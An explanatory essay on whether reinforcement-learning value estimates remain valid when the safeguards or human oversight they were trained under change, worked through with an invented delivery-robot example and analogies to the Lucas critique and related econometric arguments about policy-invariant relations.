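# Do learned value estimates still hold when the safeguards they were trained under change?

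## What is a value estimate, and how does a safeguard get into it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many of its methods rely on a value estimate, which is a learned prediction of the total reward that will follow from a situation or from an action taken in it. These predictions are learned from experience, which engineers rarely let a system gather without safeguards. For example, a safety driver sits at the wheel of a test car, or a filter blocks commands that would send a robot arm into a wall. These safeguards affect what the system experiences, so any value estimate fitted to that experience includes their effects.

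A safeguard is anything outside the learning program that blocks, alters or repairs its actions. An oversight regime is the set of safeguards in force at one time and how strict they are. Regimes change, for example when companies withdraw safety drivers once a car seems ready, or when reviewers get more work than they can check. But a value estimate is only a number, with no record of the regime it was learned under.

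### Rewards, policies and values

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the agent is in some state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability in each state.

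The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward. Most formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor of three squares and a reward of 1 for stepping into the goal at one end. With γ at 0, only the square beside the goal has any value. With γ at 1, all three squares are worth the same, so the values don't favor a shorter route. With γ at 0.9, the squares are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81 from nearest to farthest, and an agent that moves toward higher values takes the shortest route.

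The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Both definitions assume a particular policy and average over the environment's possible responses. If the policy or the environment's responses change, the correct value can change, even for a state that looks the same as before. The field's use of the word "prediction" can obscure this. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns economists that it means estimating the expected return of a fixed policy, not forecasting observable variables.

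The simplest way to learn a state's value is to average the returns that follow it. The agent acts, records the return G, and moves its estimate towards G: V(s) ← V(s) + η[G − V(s)], where η is a small step size. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate during the run, replacing G with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Estimates for later states affect those for earlier ones, so if something makes a late state look harmless, the states that lead to it soon look harmless too.

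A reward model is a learned function that scores an outcome, a step or a response as a stand-in for the true reward. It can share an architecture with a value function, but the two estimate different things. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the difference with two questions, "How good is this whole answer?" for a reward model and "How much reward remains from here?" for a value function. An outcome reward model, which predicts at every word of an answer whether the answer will end up correct, comes close to a value function when γ is 1. But the outcome model is trained on fixed labels, while the value function is usually trained on fresh runs of the current policy, so its targets change whenever the policy does.

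The contrast between reward and value matters for safeguards because values can change while the true reward stays the same. The penalty for a crash is the same whether or not anyone is watching, but the value of the states leading up to it depends on whether somebody will step in.

### Ways to intervene

Blocking removes the dangerous action from the agent's options. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls this action masking, in which the agent picks only among actions that a safety check has verified. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes a "shield" that comes in two versions. One works by blocking, giving the agent a list of safe actions before each decision, and the other corrects the agent's choice. A shield has to act early. In the paper's example of a car heading for a cliff, braking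 at the edge is too late, so the shield must keep the car out of every state from which braking would not help.

Replacement lets the agent propose any action and then swaps out the unsafe ones, so the executed action can differ from the proposed one. The substitute may be a random safe action, a standard failsafe manoeuvre, or the safe action nearest to the one proposed. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses a nearest-action filter on teams of small robots. In its simpler form, the filter lets a robot's clearance from an obstacle shrink no faster than a rate proportional to the clearance left. With a constant of one per second, a robot with two metres of clearance may close at up to two metres per second, and one with half a metre at up to half a metre per second. If the proposed velocities break this rule, the filter executes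 the closest set of velocities that obeys it.

Designers fall back on human interruption when they cannot write down which states are unsafe. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) treats interruption together with action constraints, since in both cases the action carried out differs from the one the policy chose. Unlike a verified filter, a person will miss some unsafe cases.

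With repair, the action goes through unaltered and somebody later undoes part of the damage, as when an administrator restores deleted files from a backup. Krasowski and colleagues sort methods by what they do to the action, so their scheme doesn't include repair, but repair affects the returns just as much.

### A delivery robot and its overseer

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot by one of two routes. The long route earns a reward of 6 and the short route earns 10, but on 20% of short trips the robot meets a hazard where its present policy is to drive on. Driving on carries a penalty of 100. A human overseer stops the robot in 95% of those cases, and a stop carries a penalty of 1 for the delay. The robot still earns the 10 for delivery in every case, and the trips are brief enough to ignore discounting. All the figures are invented.

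Over 1,000 short trips under this regime the robot meets 200 hazards. The overseer stops it at 190 of them and misses 10. The returns add up to 10,000 − 190 − 1,000 = 8,810, or 8.81 a trip, which is also what the formula gives:

10 − 0.2 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1) = 8.81

If a robot averages its returns, its estimate will settle near this figure and it will take the short route. Without the overseer, the same route is worth 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10. The route's value rises linearly with the catch rate c, as −10 + 19.8c, and passes the long route's value of 6 at a catch rate of about 81%.

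| Catch rate | Short route is worth | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.80 | short |
| 95% | 8.81 | short |
| 90% | 7.82 | short |
| 80% | 5.84 | long |
| 50% | −0.10 | long |
| 0% | −10.00 | long |

A value estimate can be wrong without changing the robot's decision. If the catch rate slips to 90%, the robot's stored estimate of 8.81 is too high by about 1, but the robot still picks the better route. At 80%, the estimate is too high by about 3 and the robot picks the wrong route, but it loses only 0.16 a trip by doing so. With the overseer gone, the estimate is off by 18.81, and the robot loses 16 a trip by choosing the wrong route.

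The value 8.81 is correct for the short route with this robot and this overseer, and more data from the same regime would only confirm it. The error is using it to decide what the robot should do under a different regime. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result that is consistent with this. The proof assumes a perfect filter, one that steps in only when an action would take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe indefinitely. A policy that is optimal in the filtered world, and that then runs through the same filter, earns as much in the long run as the best safe policy for the original problem. The guarantee requires the same filter in training and deployment. Some designers keep the filter in place. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which play a touchdown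 game against each other, are deployed with the filter they trained with.

The value of the road is −10 only for a robot that keeps driving when it reaches a hazard. A robot that had learned to brake for itself, with the same penalty of 1, would get 9.80 from the short route with nobody watching.

### Policy or environment?

A value depends on a policy and on the environment's response, and the overseer can be modelled as part of either. Oh and colleagues make it part of the environment. In their filtered problem, proposing action a in state s leads wherever the filter's substitute φ(s, a) would lead and earns the same reward. The agent needs no information about the filter; in its environment, steering at a wall simply results in a gentle turn. Langlois and Everitt instead include the overseer in the policy. They distinguish the agent's own "virtual" policy from the "empirical" policy, which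 describes the actions that actually occur after any intervention by the overseer.

The trips are the same under both accounts, but the action values at the hazard differ. *Proposing* to drive on has a value of −(0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1) = −5.95, because the overseer usually prevents it. *Actually* driving on has a value of −100.

Back at the depot this difference disappears. Choosing the short route is worth 8.81 either way, because the overseer is still waiting further down the road. So a log that faithfully records executed actions can yield the right price for a crash and, alongside it, a depot value that holds only while the overseer stays. (Which of these numbers ends up stored depends on the learning algorithm's update rule.)

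### Masked costs and missing states

A safeguard distorts the training data in two ways that are easy to confuse. Gadipudi and colleagues write that the filter on their robot teams hides the consequences of unsafe actions and also keeps near-collision states out of the data.

A masked cost is harm that an action would cause but that never shows in the data because the safeguard prevented it. The robot's log contains plenty of visits to the hazard (200), but the safeguard turned 190 would-be crashes into stops. The masked cost is how often the hazard occurs, times the share of cases caught, times the difference between a crash and a stop, or 0.2 × 0.95 × 99 = 18.81. A better safeguard therefore masks more. With a perfect overseer, the short route's estimated value is 9.80, and the log contains no crashes from which to learn how bad one would be.

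The returns reflect those 190 near-crashes only through the penalty of 1 per stop. Designers can raise that penalty. Krasowski and colleagues found that adding a penalty whenever the safety check intervened improved training on their pendulum and quadrotor tasks. But a penalty chosen to improve training may be unrelated to the harm it stands for, and in the robot's case it is a hundredth of that harm.

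Missing states are situations that never enter the training data because the safeguard kept the agent away from them. Suppose there is a ramp just past the hazard, where a hard swerve could still save the robot. The robot reaches the ramp 10 times in 1,000 short trips under the 95% overseer, and never under a perfect one. A neural network will still produce a value for the ramp by extrapolating from places the robot has been. That value could be too high or too low, and there is no way to tell from the log. Oh and colleagues' formalism excludes such states by construction, since the state space of their filtered problem stops at the edge of the safe set and the states beyond it have no filtered value to learn.

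Either problem can occur without the other. At the hazard, the state is familiar but its cost is hidden. A fence around a harmless yard leaves states unvisited but hides no cost, and the robot might be missing a shortcut. The two problems also need different remedies, so Gadipudi and colleagues handle them separately. Learning only from executed actions addresses the hidden cost but doesn't help with places the robots never went.

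### The mechanical and the behavioural channel

All the calculations so far vary only the catch rate. They capture the mechanical channel, in which a weaker safeguard lets different actions through and those actions change the outcomes. Anyone who knows the hazard rate and how bad a crash is can compute this effect in advance.

In the behavioural channel, people or agents act differently because the safeguard has changed. Suppose the warehouse staff hear that nobody is watching the robot any more and start keeping pallets out of its way, so that hazards fall from 20% of short trips to 5%. The short route is then worth 5, which is still worse than the long route but well above −10. Changes in behaviour can also lower the route's value while the overseer is still at the desk. An overseer who sees that the robot rarely gets into trouble may look up less often, and if the catch rate drifts from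 95% to 75%, the route's value falls to 4.85, though nobody has changed a rule. Economists know this kind of problem from the Lucas critique, the argument that relations fitted under one set of rules shift when the rules change, because people adapt.

The behavioural part can't be computed from the robot's log, because the log only records how staff behaved with an overseer present, and they may behave differently without one.

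### When a safeguard arrives

Adding a safeguard can also make a value estimate wrong, though removing one is the alarming case. If the robot had trained without the overseer, it would have learned a value of −10 for the short route and taken the long one, which is worth 6. If the overseer were then added, the short route would be worth 8.81, but the robot would keep taking the long route because its estimate for the short one would still be −10.

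The error can also go the other way, leaving the old estimate too optimistic. If the robot that brakes for itself and gets 9.80 is given an overseer who halts it four times a trip for no reason, its short route is now worth 5.80, less than the long one. Control engineers have seen something similar in practice. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a policy unaware of its filter kept attempting actions that triggered overrides, and the system oscillated between the policy's actions and the overrides. In a direct comparison in *FAITH* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning with a learned safety filter, task return fell when the policy did not train through the filter it would later run with. Safety also slipped slightly. The paper tentatively attributes this to the unadapted policy proposing more unsafe actions, which then filled the filter's own training data.

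### Safeguards among the kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a mismatch between the conditions of training and those of use, though researchers have used the term loosely. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a change in at least one of the five components that generate the data in each step of interaction. A change of safeguards can affect any of the five.

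| What changes | An example from the robot's depot |
|---|---|
| Starting states | The dispatcher stops holding the robot back on icy mornings |
| Observations | The lamp that showed the overseer was on duty goes dark |
| Execution of actions | The overseer leaves, and "drive on" now always means driving on |
| Transitions | Staff no longer clear pallets from the short route |
| Rewards | A repair crew that held the cost of a crash to 15 moves elsewhere |

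The overseer's departure fits best in the third row. This placement is an inference, because Wibowo and colleagues' own examples of changed execution are cases such as numerical rounding, pruned networks and different hardware. It also depends on which actions the log records. If the log records only proposed actions, the departure appears as a change in transitions and rewards, because the robot proposes the same actions as before but the world responds differently.

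Neither ordinary learning nor thin data counts as a shift in this scheme. Missing states are therefore a weakness that may have no effect for as long as the regime lasts, until a change in one of the five ingredients sends the agent to them.

None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for their mapping tests a change in how actions are executed. The selection is partial, though, and they cite one benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium, that disturbs executed actions. Their results still give some reason not to assume that good results in other rows of the table carry over to changes in execution. In the benchmarks they review and in their own grid-world experiments, the ranking of methods changed with the component that shifted, and no method was best for every component.

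They leave open the reverse problem of working out from the data which component is responsible. The robot example shows why this can be hard. Suppose the same robot worked at a second depot with no overseer, where it met a hazard on only 1.19% of short trips. The short route there would be worth 10 − 0.0119 × 100, which is again 8.81. A record of only routes and average returns would be the same for both depots, but only the first depot's figure would depend on someone staying at the desk.

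## What does the Lucas critique say, and does it apply to learned values?

In the 1970s, economists argued over a problem like that of the two depots. Governments were comparing untried policies using large econometric models, which are systems of equations fitted to historical data. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that these comparisons carried no useful information, however well the models forecast.

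### Lucas's argument

Lucas begins with the framework that economists were using. The economy's state next period depends on its present state y, on policy variables x such as tax rates, on random shocks ε, and on a list of fitted numbers θ:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

θ might include the share of an extra dollar that households spend. An economist estimates θ from past data, feeds in a different path for x, and computes the outcome. This works only if θ stays the same when policy changes.

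But θ summarises people's decisions, and people make decisions with the future in mind. A firm can't decide how much to invest without some view of future taxes, and it forms that view from the policy it lives under. Lucas therefore adds a rule for policy, x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)). Here λ stands for the rule's parameters, such as how sharply taxes fall in a recession, and η is noise. The economy then follows

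y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

A change in λ alters both the path of the policy variables and θ itself. Data from years under one rule give only one value of θ, so an economist needs the function θ(λ) to evaluate another rule.

Lucas did not dispute that the models forecast well. But forecasters kept refitting their equations, ignored data from before 1947, and adjusted the intercepts whenever recent errors ran in one direction. Those habits make sense if the coefficients drift. They keep the next quarter's forecast reasonably accurate, but they don't show how the coefficients would change under a new rule.

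### A tax cut, temporary or permanent

Household spending is Lucas's easiest example. It uses Milton Friedman's idea that people spend according to their permanent income, the steady yearly amount that would be worth as much to them as the income they expect. With a discount factor γ,

permanent income = (1 − γ) × (income this year + γ × expected income next year + γ² × the year after + …)

Apart from the factor 1 − γ, this is a value function with income as the reward.

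Suppose a household spends exactly its permanent income. Its earnings have a lasting part, which drifts, and a temporary part, which comes and goes. The economist John Muth had shown that the best forecast of such earnings is a weighted average of past ones, with the weight shrinking by some factor m for each year back. Spending is then

c(t) = (1 − γ)y(t) + γ(1 − m)[y(t) + m·y(t−1) + m²·y(t−2) + …]

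If γ is 0.95 and m is 0.6 (both invented figures), the household's spending this year rises by 43 cents for each extra dollar earned this year, 23 cents for each extra dollar earned last year, and 14 cents for each extra dollar earned the year before. An economist with enough records would find these weights by regression, with or without the theory, and the equation would forecast well.

Now the government announces a tax cut worth $100 a year. The fitted equation predicts $43 of extra spending in the first year, regardless of how long the cut is supposed to last. If the household knows the cut is permanent, its permanent income rises by $100 and it spends $100 more. If it knows the cut will last one year, its permanent income rises by 0.05 × $100 = $5 and it spends $5 more. The fitted coefficient is therefore less than half the right size for a permanent cut and more than eight times the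 right size for a one-year cut.

With the permanent cut, the error shrinks as the extra income enters the household's record. The equation predicts $66 in the second year and $79 in the third. Lucas shows that the error never disappears for other policies, such as a supplement that grows by a fixed percentage each year.

A policy can also change the weights. Suppose the government makes taxes fluctuate unpredictably around the same average, and this quadruples the variance of the temporary part of income. One year's income now predicts the next less well, so the best m rises to about 0.77, and the household spends only 27 cents of an extra dollar instead of 43. In Lucas's notation, the added variance is part of λ, and the amount the household spends from an extra dollar is part of θ.

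The errors can be large in realistic cases too. Lucas recalculated the effect of a tax credit for business investment, which earlier work had treated as permanent. A firm that expects the credit to end has a reason to buy equipment now. If the credit was usually off for five years and on for one, switching it on raised desired capital about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit method implied. For a credit that came often but never lasted, the ratio was about 7. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and noted that a more realistic delay would probably reduce the 4.5 figure.

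The critique's most famous application is to the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, a firm that sees its price rise cannot tell at once whether demand for its own product has risen or all prices are rising, so surprise inflation leads it to produce more. Once everyone expects the higher inflation, the extra output disappears.

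### Fort Knox

Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the vault in Kentucky where the US government stores gold, because its guards keep thieves away. A statistician comparing yearly spending on guards with yearly robberies would find no relation and might wrongly recommend dismissing the guards. Predicting what would happen without guards requires knowing what thieves want and what they can do.

The robot's overseer left a record of 190 stops per 1,000 short trips, but a guard who deters every attempt leaves no such record. Judging safeguards by how often they step in would therefore make the guards at Fort Knox seem useless. Central banks raise a similar difficulty. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) points out that the most important part of a bank's rule can be its response to situations that never arise while the rule is in force, so that response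 does not appear in the data.

### The older argument about autonomy

Lucas credited earlier economists with most of the critique, and some of their versions don't require anyone to anticipate anything. Trygve Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, imagines testing a car on a flat, dry road and finding an exact relation between the pressure on the accelerator and the car's top speed. The relation is good enough for driving the car, but it doesn't explain how the car works and could fail as soon as any part changed. Haavelmo says that such a relation has little autonomy. The laws of friction have a lot, because they hold for one part of the mechanism whatever happens in the others.

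Haavelmo took the term "autonomy" from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. A speaker in a later discussion, printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, explains that Frisch considered a feature of the economy autonomous if it stayed the same when other things changed. Tjalling Koopmans called a relation autonomous if someone could move it from one model to another.

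Haavelmo's formal version starts with several equations that hold at once. Solving them together gives equations he calls confluent, which fit the data just as well as the originals. If one original equation changes, the others still hold, but the confluent equations generally all change. The robot's 8.81 is a confluent relation because it combines the frequency of hazards, the overseer's catch rate, and the penalties for a crash and a stop. If the catch rate changes, so does the 8.81, even though the penalty for a crash is still 100.

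Haavelmo also explains why the robot's log doesn't show that the catch rate matters. A factor's potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor did. Its factual influence is how much of the variation in a particular set of data it accounts for. At the depot, the catch rate's potential influence is 19.8 per trip, the difference between having no overseer and having a perfect one. Its factual influence is zero, because it stayed at 95% throughout. Someone looking for the simplest model that fits the log would leave the catch rate out.

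Jacob Marschak's 1953 essay *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction*, which Lucas cites as a forerunner, makes the point with a monopolist who pays a sales tax. Suppose the firm can sell q units at a price of 20 − q dollars each, has no production costs, and pays $2 of tax per unit (again, invented figures). Its profit is (18 − q)q, which peaks at 9 units. The firm can find that peak from its records without knowing the demand for its product. If the tax rises to $6, profit becomes (14 − q)q and the best output is 7, but 9 still has the highest profit in the old records. A firm that knows how the tax enters its profit can correct the recorded profits by subtracting 4q.

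In reinforcement-learning terms, the profit recorded for each output is an action value, and the tax is part of the regime. The customers behave as they did before, and the firm's numbers are wrong only because they include the old tax.

Leonid Hurwicz added in 1962 that a model is structural only with respect to some class of changes. Leeper and Zha (2003) write in *Modest policy interventions* that the weaker a model's identifying assumptions, the smaller the class of changes under which it stays invariant. Calling the robot's crash cost of 100 invariant, for example, means little without specifying the change, because the cost doesn't depend on whether the overseer is at the desk but would change if the company bought a heavier robot.

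### From economies to value estimates

"Policy" means different things in economics and in research on learning agents. As Rawat notes, an economist's policy is a rule set by a government that forms part of the environment in which private agents make choices. A learning agent's policy is its own rule, which researchers usually evaluate with the environment held fixed. The counterpart of Lucas's policy rule is therefore the oversight regime.

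| In Lucas's argument | In reinforcement learning | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| The policy rule, λ | The oversight regime | The catch rate, c |
| Policy in a given period, x | What the safeguard does at a given step | A stop, or no stop |
| Fitted coefficients, θ(λ) | Q-values and state values | 8.81 for the short route |
| Private behaviour | The conduct of agents, overseers and bystanders | Where staff leave pallets |
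| Tastes and technology | The environment's dynamics and the true reward | A crash costs 100 |
| Good short-term forecasts | Low error on new data from the same regime | More trips that average 8.81 |

For the depot, θ(λ) is the line −10 + 19.8c from the previous section. Training under a 95% catch rate gives only one point on that line, which isn't enough to determine the slope.

The match in the third row is loose. Economists fit coefficients that describe how people behave, while a Q-value is an expected total that already combines behaviour, dynamics and reward, so it is unlikely to stay fixed. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo suggested that a parameter may connect the past to a new economic regime, rather than the expected value of one variable given another. A value estimate is such an expected value, given a state or an action.

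The Lucas critique is only a partial analogy for learned values, because it assumes that people look ahead and adjust to the rule. If a filter replaces a robot's unsafe commands with safe ones, the value estimate depends on the filter even if the robot has no information about it and no people are involved. Haavelmo and Marschak's arguments apply to this case because they don't require anticipation.

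*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) interprets Lucas's θ(λ) in terms of a system and its controller. Suppose a disturbance of size z would become Az in the next period if left alone. A controller responds with Fz, and each unit of response changes the next disturbance by B, so the next disturbance observed is (A + BF)z. If A is 1.2, B is 1 and F is −0.7, disturbances halve every period and the system looks stable. Without the controller, they would grow by 20% a period. The paper argues that Lucas overstated how hard it is to separate the system from its controller. In this example, anyone who knows B and F can recover A by subtracting BF from the observed 0.5.

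*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026), which restates the critique for learned models of an economy, gives a condition under which such a separation is enough. If the rule affects outcomes only through the action it selects, an analyst can put in a new rule and recompute the outcomes. If people's present choices depend on what they expect of the whole future rule, the analyst must also work out how they will behave under the new one. A filter on a robot in an empty warehouse meets the first condition, but an overseer surrounded by staff who know the schedule may not.

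Lucas's critique proper applies to the behavioural channel, and the older argument about autonomy covers the mechanical one. The two channels also interact. Under the 95% overseer, the robot loses 5.95 on average per hazard, so if careless staff cause one more hazard per 100 short trips, the route loses about 0.06 a trip. With no overseer, the same carelessness loses it 1 a trip, about 17 times as much. Data from a strict regime can therefore make people's behaviour look unimportant, even though it would matter much more if the safeguards were relaxed.

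The robot could keep learning, but this has the same limits as the forecasters' habit of refitting. It corrects the estimate only after the robot has had crashes that the estimate should have predicted. If the overseer leaves and the robot updates its estimate with a step size of 0.01, the estimate will take about 17 short trips, on average, to fall from 8.81 to below 6, where the robot switches to the long route. By then the robot will have crashed three or four times.

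### How often do the rules really change?

Christopher Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, accepted Lucas's logic but thought economists had exaggerated its importance, and he called the critique "a cautionary footnote". Brainard and Perry (1982) set out the reasons in their *Editors' Summary* of the journal issue. Few policy decisions are genuine changes of rule. The public has learned to distrust announcements of new rules, because governments consist of many people with shifting influence and because a government may gain from announcing a rule and then dropping it. Policymakers also tend to change course slowly as evidence comes in. The relations between policy and the economy should therefore change gradually, and sudden shifts should be no more likely than when technology changes.

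Lucas had partly answered this in advance by arguing that an explicitly temporary tax surcharge changes spending habits at once, and that slow changes still matter in the long run. Empirical tests have given conflicting results on how much the critique matters for actual monetary policy.

Part of Sims's reply carries over to safeguards. Overseers get tired, take holidays and hand over to colleagues, and data gathered over a long period average over this variation, so one more distracted afternoon is not a change of regime. *Policy Choice in Time Series by Empirical Welfare Maximization* (2022) makes the same distinction in economics. Its planner can choose this period's policy while treating the regime as fixed, or choose the regime itself, which affects outcomes both directly and through people's expectations.

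But Sims's reassurance depends on a sceptical public that takes time to change its mind. A filter's effect on a robot doesn't depend on the public and ends as soon as an engineer switches the filter off. Companies also remove safeguards in ways that leave little room for doubt, such as leaving the driver's seat visibly empty. Sudden jumps are therefore much more plausible for safeguards than they were for Sims's central bankers.

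### Modest interventions

Leeper and Zha made the idea behind Sims's reply measurable. In their model, the growth of the money supply switches at random between a tight regime, with growth of about 3% a year, and a loose one, with about 13%. The public can't observe the regime and infers it from money growth, starting 98% sure that it is the tight one. A policy action has a direct effect, which it would have even if nobody's beliefs about the regime changed, and an expectations-formation effect, which comes from changes in those beliefs.

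Their modesty statistic divides the direct effect by its usual variation under the current regime. A value near 2 or above is a warning that people may conclude the regime has changed. Leeper and Zha's simulations give these results for output after four years, in standard deviations of the direct effect:

| Monetary expansion | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Small push every month for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
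| Half that push every month | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Same total as the first row, packed into 4 months | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| As the first row, but loose regimes last 1 year on average instead of 10 | 3.45 | −1.20 |
| As the first row, but with regimes closer together (6.4% and 9.4%) | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The forecast is least accurate for the small, steady push. Each month's push is less than one standard deviation, but together they lead the public to believe that the regime has changed, and this change in beliefs cancels the entire gain in output. The short burst makes people nearly certain of a new regime for a few months, before they return to their earlier beliefs. The statistic can also raise a false alarm, as in the last row, where people's beliefs barely changed. Leeper and Zha found that many of the actions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest by this measure.

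Economists still rely on the argument. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses it to defend calculating what would happen if a central bank held interest rates to a chosen path. To keep to that path, the bank would have to surprise people repeatedly, in ways that differ systematically from its usual surprises. People who look ahead would eventually notice, so the defence works only while the surprises are small.

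### What would count as a modest change of safeguard?

Suppose the depot staff judge the overseer's vigilance by the number of crashes. With a 95% catch rate, 1,000 short trips bring 10 crashes on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the catch rate slips to 93%, the expected number rises to 14, which is only 1.3 standard deviations above normal, so staff have little reason to notice. Over 10,000 trips, the same slip brings 140 crashes instead of 100, which is about 4 standard deviations above normal. Staff who keep count will by then have concluded that the overseer is less vigilant, just as a small change in the money supply becomes noticeable if it persists.

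Suppose the overseer leaves the desk for just 20 short trips out of the 1,000. The robot meets about four hazards during those trips and crashes at all of them. The expected number of crashes over the 1,000 trips is still only about 14, so the absence is modest by Leeper and Zha's standard. But the short route is worth −10 while the overseer is away, and the robot still estimates it at 8.81.

Leeper and Zha's forecaster has data on past policy surprises and has used them to estimate how the economy responds. The forecast for a modest intervention therefore already includes the direct effect and misses only the effect of changed beliefs. The robot's value estimate has no input for the overseer's presence, so it misses the direct effect as well. Even if a change is too small for anyone to notice and adjust their behaviour, the estimate still misses its direct, mechanical effect.

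For the mechanical channel, a better test is to call a change modest if it would not alter the agent's decision. By that test, a permanent slip to 93% is harmless, even though staff will eventually notice it. How large a slip is harmless depends on the value of the alternatives. If the long route were worth 8.5 instead of 6, the short route would be the wrong choice after the same slip, because it would be worth only about 8.41.

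The effect of a change also depends on how long people expect it to last. In Leeper and Zha's simulations, the effect of changed beliefs on output fell by about two-thirds when people expected loose regimes to be short. Similarly, staff have little reason to reorganise the warehouse if they know the overseer will be back on Monday.

Lucas recommended announcing changes rather than keeping them small enough to escape notice. He argued that people's response to a rule they understand can be estimated from past data, but that nobody can forecast how they will react when they discover an unannounced change. At the depot, this would mean telling the staff when the overseer is on duty. They would then adapt fully to each arrangement, and comparing the hazard rates recorded with and without the overseer would show how much they adapted.

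## Do structural models predict better than reduced-form ones when the rules change?

Many economists took Lucas's advice and built structural models, whose parts are supposed to stay fixed when the rules change. Others thought those parts were mostly guesswork and focused on experiments. The two camps have argued ever since, but they have checked a fair number of predictions against what happened after the rules changed.

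### The dispute

A structural economist writes down what people want, what they know and what options they have, then uses data to estimate quantities such as how much a family values a year of schooling. To evaluate a new rule, the economist changes the options and computes what the same people would choose. This works even for an untried rule, provided the description of the people is right.

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke made the opposing case in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010). They argued that empirical work had improved because researchers had turned to randomised trials and natural experiments, in which chance or a quirk of the law decides who gets the treatment. They also argued that structural models rest on assumptions that data rarely support, and that readers struggle to tell which assumption is responsible for a result.

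The Vietnam draft lottery is a standard example of a natural experiment. The US government drew birthdays at random to set the order in which young men were called up, so men with low and high numbers should otherwise have been alike. Angrist used the gap in their later earnings to estimate that service had cost white veterans about 15% of their income by the early 1980s. The calculation assumes that a man's number affected his earnings only through military service. But a man with a low number had a reason to stay in college to avoid the draft, and college also affects earnings.

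In *Structural vs. atheoretic approaches to econometrics*, Keane (2010) argues that all econometric work relies heavily on prior assumptions, and that structural work differs mainly in making them explicit. This is a fair point about experiments, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

Another 2010 essay, James Heckman's *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, separates three questions: what a policy did where it ran, what it would do somewhere else, and what an untried policy would do. A good experiment can answer the first with almost no theory. Forecasting an untried policy requires knowing something that stays the same under the old and new rules, but it may not require knowing much. Heckman credits Jacob Marschak with the idea that an economist needs to identify only the invariant quantities, or combinations of them, that the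 policy question requires, and calls this Marschak's maxim. For example, Marschak's monopolist could correct old profit records for a higher sales tax without knowing the demand curve.

### Do fitted relations break when policy changes?

If Lucas was right, equations fitted before a change of policy should often fail afterwards. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, looked for evidence of this in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually none that supported the critique, and their own example, the demand for money in the UK, counted against it. A later meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found some apparent support, but the support vanished once the analysis discounted models with questionable specifications.

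Much of this evidence comes from a test for what econometricians call super exogeneity. Suppose an outcome x equals the sum of the present and all expected future values of a policy variable z, and that each period z is on average φ times its previous value. The sum is z/(1 − φ), so a regression of x on z gives a coefficient of 1/(1 − φ). If policy becomes more persistent and φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the coefficient should rise from 2 to 5. Researchers check for a break in both the policy equation and the outcome equation. If only the policy equation breaks, they conclude that the Lucas critique doesn't apply.

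That conclusion depends on the test being able to detect a break. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this with an artificial economy in which the critique was true by construction, and found that the test could not reliably detect the critique in samples of realistic size. Lindé's 1999 thesis, *Essays on the Effects of Fiscal and Monetary Policy*, gives detailed figures from an earlier version. Households and firms in the model look ahead, and the central bank follows a rule for money growth that Lindé estimated separately for three chairmen of the Federal Reserve. Lindé switched the rule halfway through each simulated history and then tested two fitted equations, one for how much money households hold and one for how much they spend. The table covers the histories in which the test detected the policy change, and shows how often it still classed the fitted equation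 as stable.

| Change of chairman | Money, 100 years | Money, 200 years | Spending, 100 years | Spending, 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns to Greenspan | 0.1% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| Burns to Volcker | 40% | 9% | 94% | 83% |
| Volcker to Greenspan | 37% | 20% | 24% | 14% |
| Greenspan to Volcker | 85% | 79% | 85% | 83% |

Every figure in the table is an error rate. Lindé regarded 100 years as about the most annual data that real studies have had. The two fitted equations simplify the ones that hold in the model, which may have made the results worse, but Lindé points out that a researcher with real data would probably make the same simplification.

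A similar test could easily fail at the depot. Suppose the overseer's catch rate falls from 95% to 80%, which is enough to make the short route the wrong choice. Someone then compares the average return on the last 100 short trips before the change with the average on the first 100 after it. The expected drop is 2.97 per trip, but rare crashes make the averages so noisy that this is only about 1.4 standard errors, so a standard test would usually miss the drop.

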